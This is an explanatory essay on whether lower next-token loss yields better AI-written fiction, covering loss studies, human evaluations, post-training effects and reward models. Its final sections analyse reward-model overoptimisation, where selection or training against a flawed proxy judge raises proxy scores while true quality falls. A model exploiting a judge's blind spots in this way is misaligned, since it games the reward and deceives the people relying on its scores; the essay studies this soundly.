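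In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues made a broader comparison, using more than 6,000 checkpoints from models that included transformers and Mamba, a design that keeps a running memory of the text it has processed. They varied the training data, design, size and training settings, then compared the loss on general text with the loss on nine standard sets of questions. For models trained on the same data, nearly the same curve related the two losses whatever the design or size, but changing the training data shifted that curve.

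The following models had between 417 and 421 million weights and were each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web text. The Pile is a mixture of sources, and the researchers used an uncopyrighted version of it. The question losses here are averages over five of the question sets.

| Training data | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
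| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text, but their losses on the questions differed by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the questions than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two designs gave similar results when trained on the same data, although the gap of 0.16 for FineWeb-Edu isn't trivial.

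Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage over C4 came from MMLU, a set of exam questions covering many subjects. On two sets of questions about everyday situations, the Llama trained on C4 did slightly better.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer to each question, not how many questions the models got right. Loss can fall without accuracy improving. On one set of hard science questions, a Mamba model's loss fell along the expected curve even though the model never did better than guessing. The models also didn't have to write anything. The study therefore shows that models trained on the same data with equal loss on general text also have equal loss elsewhere, but not whether readers would find their writing equally good.

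### When lower loss has failed to predict better results

Studies of accuracy have found more irregular patterns. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier project. Only 18 of them (39%) showed improvement smooth enough for a simple formula to predict performance from the loss. On the other 28, performance fell as the loss improved, showed no clear trend, varied widely, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

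Lower loss may still have helped on the other 61% of tasks. A task on which performance suddenly jumps still benefits from a better model, even though nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller ones. But the 39% figure is a serious problem for anyone who wants to convert a particular reduction in loss into an expected improvement in quality.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of test text could reverse a comparison between two groups of models, one trained on C4 and the other on a dataset called RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on a conversational question-answering task than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better, even though the models and their answers had not changed.

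The results also depended on how the experiments were set up. One common-sense test showed an irregular pattern in the first project and a clean one in a second, which used more answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This evidence all comes from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make the results more predictable.

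Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reconcile these results with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They conclude that loss is a good guide to ability while the training data stays fixed, but not when the data changes. To check this, they compared two versions of the transformer that place a normalisation step at different points. On several tasks that small models can do, models with equal loss had similar accuracy whichever version they used. This result is useful because it concerns correct answers, but the models were small, with at most a few hundred million weights.

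Changing how a model generates text can also break the connection between low loss and good text. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many tokens at each step, instead of writing from left to right. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compared an older diffusion model, MDLM, with DiDi-Instruct, a model designed to need fewer steps. It used GPT-2 Large to calculate the perplexity of each model's text. With 16 steps, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 4.6 times lower, but a language model acting as judge gave both sets of texts the same average quality score and found MDLM's much more varied.

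This comparison used 40 texts from each model. Across eight comparisons with different settings, DiDi-Instruct always had the lower perplexity, but MDLM had the higher quality score in seven and tied in the other. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated sensible passages. Repetition makes text easy to predict, as in the earlier example of a file that repeats one sentence a thousand times. Amin and colleagues also prove that if researchers score each text separately and average two such scores, some generator that writes only two different texts can match the best possible result.

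Perplexity here differs from training loss because GPT-2 Large scored text that the diffusion models had written, whereas next-token loss scores a model's predictions of text that people wrote. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also found perplexity to be an unreliable guide to fluency, this time in ordinary language models that they had steered towards particular topics. Repetitive text scored well, and fluent text in a complex style could score badly. The share of different words in each text tracked fluency more closely. They used a language model to judge fluency too, but checked its verdicts against human ratings of 1,200 texts and found reasonable agreement, with a kappa of 0.62.

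Amin and colleagues also measured loss on human-written text. Lowering MDLM's temperature from 1 to 0.9 raised this loss by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token in all 15 cases they tested. But when they sampled at that temperature with slightly coarser random numbers, all five of their language-model judges preferred the resulting texts on average, at every number of steps tested. They also compared an early checkpoint with one from much later in training. The later checkpoint's loss was lower by at least 0.43 nats per token, but its text had higher perplexity than the early checkpoint's when generated in two to eight steps. With 64 steps or more, the later checkpoint's text had lower perplexity.

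A diffusion model chooses the tokens in a single step independently. If it has to fill in the name of a city, it may correctly give high probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles" but write "New Angeles". The loss measures how well it predicts each missing token, not whether the tokens it fills in at the same step make sense together. A model that writes one token at a time doesn't have this problem, because it can take "New" into account before choosing the next word. Its loss may therefore be a better guide to how well it writes than a diffusion model's loss.

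### Using loss to compare two models

Loss has been most reliable for comparing models that learned from the same data and generate text in the same way. One reason is that the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for any two models measured on the same text, so any difference comes from their predictions. Those predictions can still be wrong in many ways, as the gibberish and patchy models show. But models with the same data and similar training probably learn things in a similar order, so those with equal loss tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different strengths. For example, one may answer exam questions better and questions about everyday life worse.

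Theis and colleagues gave a related warning in 2015 about an earlier study, which had found that people more often mistook a model's pictures for real ones when the model had a higher likelihood. They pointed out that all of the models had been trained on the same kind of objective and that the pictures were small patches. They suggested that the correlation might disappear with a different set of models.

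Suppose a developer reduces a model's loss on fiction from 2.0 to 1.9 nats and says the model now writes better stories. The claim is plausible if the developer trained both versions on the same corpus, used the same tokenizer and decoding method for both, and measured both losses on the same unseen stories. If the developer also added a million legal documents to the corpus or switched to a diffusion model, the lower loss is much weaker evidence for the claim.

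Even in the favourable case, the developer needs evidence that connects loss to the chosen standard of quality. Meena's judges rated short chat replies, and the larger studies mostly tested answers to set questions. A developer could train several versions on one corpus of stories and ask trained writers to compare their passages, as in the passage target. If the writers consistently preferred the versions with lower loss, the developer could use loss to choose between later versions of the same model. The developer would need to pay for new judgements whenever the data or the method of writing changed.

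## Prompting the trained model and judging what it writes

Anyone with the trained model can test the prompting reading, that people can easily get good novels out of the model, by asking it for a text and having people read the result. The test requires no theorem and no access to the training code. But the tester makes several decisions between requesting the text and having it read, and each can improve or spoil the text without any change to the loss.

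### Running the test

The tester should write down six decisions before generating anything:

1. Choose the model. A base model shows what training on prediction achieved by itself, while a chatbot also shows the effects of post-training.
2. Write the prompts. A prompt tells the model what kind of document to continue, but it can also supply a plot, characters and samples of good prose. A base model needs a prompt that looks like the opening of a document instead of a request.
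3. Fix the decoding method, since the same weights can produce loops at one setting and incoherence at another.
4. Decide how many drafts the model will write for each prompt.
5. Set a rule for choosing among the drafts and for editing them. Any choice adds the taste of whoever makes it.
6. Arrange a blind comparison with human writing. The skill of the human writers determines how good the model's text has to be to win.

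### An experiment with fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon ran this test under two conditions. Almost all the trained writers came from Master of Fine Arts programmes. To imitate each of the 50 authors, they worked from a prompt containing 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of the passage to write. In the first condition, three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

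Three trained writers and five lay readers judged each pair of passages on quality and, separately, on closeness to the original author's style. Nobody judged their own work. The table shows the share of pairs in which a majority chose the AI passage.

| Judges | Question | Prompted chatbots | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained writers | Style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
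| Lay readers | Quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers | Style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preferences on both quality and style. Lay readers chose the AI text more often on quality with and without fine-tuning, but they had no clear preference on style until after fine-tuning.

A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), covers the same experiment with a larger panel of 516 general readers. These readers significantly preferred the prompted chatbots' passages on quality, whereas the 56% in the table could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages.

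The companion paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If $p$ is the probability that a reader chooses AI, then

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

After fine-tuning, the trained writers' odds ratio for quality was 1.87, which corresponds to a 58% chance of choosing AI (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 63%). For the prompted chatbots it was 0.13, or about 27%. These figures are closer to 50% than those in the table because the table counts majority votes, which exaggerate a preference. If three independent judges each choose AI 58% of the time, a majority of them will choose it 62% of the time.

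The 62% also comes from only 30 AI passages. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs. If the pairs were independent, winning 56 of them would be significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.02. But if verdicts on the same AI passage have a correlation of 0.3, the p-value rises to about 0.07. The fine-tuned models therefore haven't met the passage target set earlier, which required a study large enough to detect a true rate of 55%, but they have come close enough to make a larger study worth funding.

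### The same loss on different text

To build the training data, Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained the model to produce the passage when given its summary and the author's name. They call this supervised fine-tuning and ran it through OpenAI's service. Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises next-token loss on the desired response, here the author's text. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's code to confirm that it used this loss, but the procedure involved no reward and no judge.

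The loss formula was almost certainly the same as in the base model's training, but the researchers applied it to different text, and the trained writers went from rejecting the model's passages to preferring them. This supports the earlier point that anyone making a claim about next-token loss has to specify the text as well as the formula.

Besides the new text, the numbers of chatbots and authors also changed between the two conditions, from three chatbots and 50 authors to one chatbot and 30 authors. Comparing the conditions author by author removes the difference in authors. In this comparison, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 13 percentage points. The median gain on style was 34 points. Both gains are smaller than the jumps in the trained writers' verdicts, probably because general readers made most of the judgements and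 their verdicts had less room to change.

The researchers also repaired the fine-tuned models' passages. If a model copied from the original passage or left out part of the summary, they generated another version. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling and "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". The paper describes this cleaning only for the fine-tuned models. It may have mattered little, but it could have removed contradictions from the models' passages that readers would still have noticed in the human ones.

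The fine-tuned models had another advantage because the researchers kept only the original passage out of the training data, not the rest of the book. A model asked to write a scene from *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* could already have learned the narrator's voice and the names of her friends from the surrounding chapters. Human writers who hadn't read the book saw only 20 excerpts.

### When later training makes the writing worse

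Fine-tuning probably brought out an ability to write literary prose that GPT-4o already had, although the results of the first condition alone would have suggested that it had not learned to do so. Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors with few books as for those with many. The researchers had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, and across authors the amount of text had almost no relation to the win rate. If the model had been learning to write from scratch, more text should have helped.

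Fine-tuning removed, among other things, the habitual style of a chatbot. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to judge passages less favorably when the detector scored them as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

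Studies that follow one model through its training help locate the source of such habits. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion weights: the base model and the versions saved after it was trained to imitate example answers, then on preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint continued thousands of human stories from partway through. The researchers measured how unevenly the subject shifted from sentence to sentence, because human writers tend to stay on one subject and then jump to another.

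For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after imitation training and 22% by the end of training. Strongly emotional sentences also became rarer, and neutral ones more common. The final model continued professional and amateur stories in nearly the same style, so the difference between the two groups was more than 90% smaller than in the human writing.

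Comparing the base model with the next checkpoint is complicated because the base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in a chat format. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, avoided this problem by giving every checkpoint the same plain prompt. They collected 1,389 very short stories from two families of smaller models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and used the base model of each family to compute the loss on the other family's stories. The loss on Zephyr's stories fell from 2.11 nats per token for the base model to 1.58 after training on example answers (a drop in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9), and later preference training hardly changed it. OLMo-2's stories also became more predictable after training on example answers, but by only 9%.

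Training on example answers usually uses next-token loss too. The same loss therefore appears to have made stories more predictable when the training text was a set of assistant-style answers, and to have removed a chatbot's clichés when the training text was novels. People did not judge which stories were better in either study of checkpoints, so the more predictable stories may still have been better. Both studies show that a chatbot's fiction is poor evidence of the fiction its base model could write.

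Post-training may also explain why assistants struggle to keep a mystery unresolved. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares a model built for creative writing with two general assistants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On its test of whether a mystery remains unresolved, it reports scores below 8% for both assistants and 32.2% for its own model. It suggests that assistants learn to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, which is useful in conversation but a problem early in a detective story. Opus 4.8 did better on three other tests, including one of whether the opening situation is clear. These are the developers' own tests, so someone else needs to check the explanation.

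### When good writing owes little to the loss

Good output is just as hard to interpret, because the prompt may contain much of the invention, as it did in the fifty-author experiment. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the model had to write 250 words from a summary of about 190 words. The summary specified a phone call, a purchase, an absent boyfriend, the narrator's reaction to a television image and their order, all of which Moshfegh had thought of. The contest therefore tested who could better turn a detailed plan into prose, and its result may not apply to a person who wants a novel but has no plan.

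Selection can account for an even larger share of a good result. In the first condition, a trained writer had about a 27% chance of preferring the AI passage. Suppose somebody generated three passages for each prompt and could tell which, if any, would beat the human one. If the three were independent, at least one would win with probability $1-0.73^3$, or about 61%. An unreported choice among three drafts could therefore improve the result nearly as much as fine-tuning on an author's complete works. The real gain would be smaller, because selectors make mistakes and drafts resemble each other, but readers can't evaluate a demonstration that leaves out the number of drafts.

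To measure one contribution, the tester has to vary it and hold the others still:

- For the prompt, give the same model the full summary and then only its first sentence.
- For the data, fine-tune one copy of a model on novels and another on the same amount of ordinary web text.
- For post-training, compare a base model with the chatbot made from it, using the same prompts.
- For selection, have judges compare the first draft with the chosen one.
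- For the loss, train two copies on the same text with different losses.

The fifty-author experiment doesn't make the last comparison, and neither do the checkpoint studies, because preference training changes the data along with the objective.

The separate gains from prompting and fine-tuning needn't add up to their combined gain. Suppose a model wins 10% of comparisons initially, 20% with a better prompt, 30% with fine-tuning and 60% with both. The better prompt adds 10 percentage points without fine-tuning and 30 with it. Because there is no single correct answer to how much of the 60% is due to the prompt, a tester should report all four numbers.

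### Good texts that are too much alike

A judge who reads one text can't tell whether the model would give the next person nearly the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by collecting 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared pairs of responses on a scale where 1 is the most similar. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

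How alarming this is depends on how similar varied answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. For a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses shared by the original team and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a decoding method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

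Counts of ideas are easier to interpret than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the responses the original team had collected for a similar request. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the high figures might reflect human writing, but nobody knows how often people would choose a river for this request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

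That missing figure matters for what the uniformity says about the loss. Suppose people used a river in 40% of such metaphors. A model that used one 80.5% of the time would have an expected loss at least 0.39 nats per metaphor above the minimum on human text, because

$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.805}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.195}\approx 0.39$$

Next-token training on that text would push the model towards more variety, so the excess of rivers would have to come from other training data, a later objective, the decoding method or a failure to reach the minimum loss. If people used a river 80% of the time, the same output would be almost exactly what minimising the loss would produce. An editor might find the repetition tedious in either case.

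Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of classifiable responses with the original prompt and about 35% with the most effective rewordings. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test the quality of the metaphors. Changing the training examples may help too. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that an altered form of instruction tuning produced more varied stories and mostly maintained their quality scores, though automatic systems assigned those scores.

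Uniformity also reduces the benefit of generating several drafts and keeping the best. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the best of ten gains about 15 points. If the drafts are nearly identical and the standard deviation is 3, it gains fewer than 5. A tester can check for uniformity by giving judges a set of ten stories by the model and a set of ten by different people, and asking which set they would rather read.

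### From passages to whole stories and novels

Human ratings of complete short stories are fairly favourable to the models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 100 human stories and 100 by five language models without knowing the sources. On a five-point scale, the AI stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, but these were two significant results out of 11, which makes them weaker evidence. The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction posted on Reddit, and matching them is much easier than matching the recent magazine fiction used in the story target.

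When a language model rated the same stories, it gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity, originality and four other qualities. Its ratings of surprise in the human stories had almost no relation to people's ratings. There is more reason to use automatic judges for longer texts, because people take longer to read them, but other studies have also found these judges unreliable. *POLARIS* (2026) tested whether two model judges gave the same verdict when the order of two stories was swapped. For stories with nearly equal scores, one judge did so 58% of the time and the other 31%. Choosing at random would give the same verdict 50% of the time, so the second judge was often responding to the order. When asked which text was more creative, one of the judges tested by Nik Khah and Bahreini preferred the scrambled words of a story to the story itself 87% of the time.

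Human evaluations of longer AI fiction are small. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports human ratings of 15 complete long stories, written using three methods of keeping track of a story's world. The best method scored 84.5 out of 100 and the worst 80.1. Readers differed by an average of 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, so with only five stories per method, the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated. The automatic judge's scores correlated moderately with readers' ratings overall (0.55), but less on style and creativity (0.38).

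To evaluate entire books, *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate five passages sampled from each AI book. Their agreement was 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when judges agree only by chance. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used two volunteers per book and describes the result as a limited assessment. Readers in these evaluations didn't compare the AI books with published novels, so even high ratings wouldn't show whether the AI books were as good. The evaluations are small partly because of the labour involved, which *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) lists among the main obstacles to judging stories of more than 100,000 tokens.

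The passage results are consistent with very different outcomes for whole novels. A 90,000-word novel contains 225 passages of 400 words. If readers preferred whichever of two novels had the better passage more often, and the fine-tuned model won each passage independently with probability 58%, its novel would win about 99% of the time. But if each passage also had a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier chapter, only about 10% of the model's novels would be free of contradictions, and a judge reading isolated passages wouldn't notice any of them.

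Chakrabarty and Dhillon said that the models of the time couldn't write long narratives that balanced coherence, theme and plot without help, but they expected that to change. Passages test whether a model can write good sentences, which a novel needs. They are good evidence against the claim that fine-tuned models can't write literary prose, but weak evidence that a model can write a novel.

### Measuring "easily prompted"

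Almost any chatbot will produce an excellent novel if the prompt contains the novel and asks for a copy. The prompting reading includes the word "easily" to exclude this case, but the word needs a definition. A useful definition would measure what the person contributed and credit the model with the rest.

Measured by information, a person who writes a detailed plan contributes far more to the text than a person who picks a draft. Choosing one draft out of $N$ supplies at most $\ln N$ nats, so choosing from 100 drafts supplies at most 4.6 nats, about as much as two or three tokens of ordinary prose at 2 nats each. The 190-word summary for the Moshfegh passage could supply around 500 nats.

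Measuring the difficulty in time gives a different result, and is closer to what people mean by "easy". At 250 words a minute, reading 100 drafts takes 2.7 hours for a 400-word passage and 600 hours for a 90,000-word novel. Selecting from 100 drafts is therefore practical for a passage but not for a novel, unless an automatic judge does the reading.

A tester could combine the two by reporting a win rate $W(w, N)$, the share of blind comparisons that the model's text wins when a user writes a prompt of $w$ words and keeps the best of $N$ drafts. The users should be people who might want a novel and have no special practice at prompting, and they should choose their drafts without seeing the judges' verdicts. The tester would measure $W$ for prompts of, say, 20, 200 and 2,000 words, with one draft and with ten, and record the hours each user spent. Users should write their prompts in a fixed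 period of work rather than refine them through repeated attempts to win this contest.

A reasonable threshold for a passage is that $W(50, 1)$ reaches 50% against trained writers, and for a novel that it reaches 50% against published books after no more than a day of the user's time. A model that needs a 2,000-word outline could still help a novelist who has one, but its developer should claim only that it turns outlines into good prose. The developer of a fine-tuned model should also state which books it learned from, since those are part of the learning setup under Turner's third reading.

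## Building the loss from judgements of quality

Whoever chooses the training text sets the standard of quality for next-token loss. A developer can instead ask people which of a model's outputs are better, then train the model to produce outputs that score well. This removes the most obvious objection to next-token loss, because the training code scores text that the model wrote. But people can't read every output during training, so the scores come from a reward model, as in the summarisation experiments.

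### From comparisons to a training signal

The reward model gives each response a score, $r$, and learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual formula for connecting scores to choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If story A scores 1.2 and story B scores 0.2, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The reward model's own loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 means that a story would probably be chosen over one with a score of 2, not that it is good.

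The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training minimizes the loss $-R$, where $R = r-\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ is the quantity from the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the new and starting models' probabilities for the response.

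We can work out what a perfect minimiser of this loss would write, as we did for next-token loss. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average of $R$ over the model's responses equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. KL divergence is never negative, so the loss is lowest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The perfect minimiser therefore writes what the starting model wrote, with each response reweighted by its score.

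Suppose the starting model writes a good story 1% of the time, and the reward model gives good stories a score of 2 and all others 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of a good story rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and 36% of the output is good. The earlier prompt, which was 50 times as likely to begin a good document as a bad one, had about the same effect. With $\beta=0.2$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and 99.6% of the output is good.

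The same reweighting can make the model almost always write the text that only a slight majority of judges prefer. Suppose 60% of the judges are lay readers who choose story A over story B 80% of the time, and the other 40% are trained writers who choose A 20% of the time. Overall, A wins 56% of comparisons, so its score is 0.24 higher than B's. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained model writes A about 99% of the time, even though 40% of the judgements came from trained writers, who usually chose B.

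Next-token loss doesn't concentrate probability in this way. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites it as a reward to show how the two kinds of training are related. In this version, the model draws a token from its own distribution. The reward is 0 if the token differs from the one in the text, and 1 divided by the token's probability if it matches. If writers use "raining" 30% of the time in some context and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the average reward for "raining" is 0.3/0.1, or 3. This average falls as the model uses the word more often, and it reaches 1 for every token when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies. Training then no longer favours one token over another. A score for quality doesn't fall when the model writes the same thing more often, so only the penalty for drifting preserves any variety.

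### What InstructGPT gained

The best-known early success is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how about 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. Each ranking covered four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine supplies 36 comparisons. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the example responses, using about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts.

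The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from imitating the example responses, so the best way to isolate the reward's contribution is to compare InstructGPT with a 175-billion-weight model that had only been through the imitation stage. The contractors preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of those comparisons.

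Next-token loss and quality also diverged during the imitation stage. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the training data, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so OpenAI trained for 16 passes.

The project defined "better" by its contractors' judgements, as the paper states. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. It had therefore learned something more general than the quirks of a few people. However, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged outputs to train the reward model, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

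Training on the reward also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced this decline by mixing next-token training on GPT-3's original data into the reinforcement learning. The final InstructGPT models were therefore trained on an objective that combined judged quality with prediction.

### What a low loss now requires

Turner's physical reading is closer to true for this loss, because the loss is low only when the reward model scores the text highly. Whether that text is good depends on how well the reward model judges quality.

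The idealised reading holds if the scores track quality exactly, $\beta$ is small enough, and the starting model gives good text some probability. The third condition is needed because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. But as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so everyone who typed the same request for a detective novel would get the same book.

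InstructGPT supports the prompting reading for everyday instructions. To make the comparison fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's instruction that would make GPT-3 respond well. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the best text they found 71% of the time, so ordinary users could get better responses without this search. The prompts included requests for short stories, but the contractors did not judge any novels.

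A commenter on Turner's post proposed a way to extend the method to novels. One language model would learn to imitate existing novels. A second would learn to predict the reviews or student dissertations that people would write about a novel. Crowd workers would rate how favourable thousands of real reviews and dissertations were, and a third model would learn to predict those ratings. Together, the second and third models would score any new novel, and the first model would train on those scores. The commenter still doubted that the resulting novels would have consistent plots if the models were transformers.

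The proposal solves the problem of reading time, because a program could score a draft in seconds. But it rewards a novel for resembling books that reviewers praised, possibly for reasons that aren't in the text, such as the author's reputation. Dissertations are a particularly doubtful source, since a student can write a hostile dissertation about a masterpiece.

### How a judge's mistakes affect selection

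Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge's score for each draft is its true quality plus an error, which follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. We generate 100 drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

With a perfect judge, the best of 100 drafts has an average quality of 2.51. With the noisy judge, the scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages $2.51\times\sqrt2$, or 3.55. Half of the variance in scores comes from quality and half from error, so on average half of that high score is real:

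$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}]=3.55\times\frac{1}{1+1}\approx 1.77$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general formula behind this calculation. The noisy judge wastes most of the drafts, since a perfect judge could reach 1.77 with only 16. Averaging three judges with independent errors would raise the result to 2.17. In the commenter's proposal, the errors accumulate instead. If the predicted ratings correlated at 0.8 with real ones, the real ones correlated at 0.7 with quality, and the errors were independent, the best of 100 drafts would average only 1.40.

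This noisy judge would put a random pair of drafts in the right order 75% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model. But as long as the error behaves the same way for every draft, a higher score means higher expected quality, so more selection always helps.

Suppose a second judge measures quality perfectly, except that one draft in 1,000 contains a kind of pretentious nonsense. These drafts have a true quality of −2, but the judge scores them 6. This judge orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table gives the average true quality of the draft each judge selects.

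| Number of drafts | Judge with bell-curve errors | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

The judge with the blind spot is better when choosing among up to 100 drafts but disastrous with 10,000, because at least one of the 10,000 almost certainly contains the nonsense. A very accurate reward model can therefore still produce a very bad writer. Accuracy on ordinary drafts measures how often the judge is wrong about them, but strong selection favours the drafts it gets wrong. A test set of 500 random pairs would include one pair with the nonsense on average, and has about a 37% chance of including none.

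### How far training can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this decline. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to match those labels. They then selected responses with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and measured how the gold scores changed.

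The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They expressed both as functions of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For Best-of-N, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty). The Best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, the peak would be at $d=2$, which corresponds to about 147 drafts because the KL divergence for Best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

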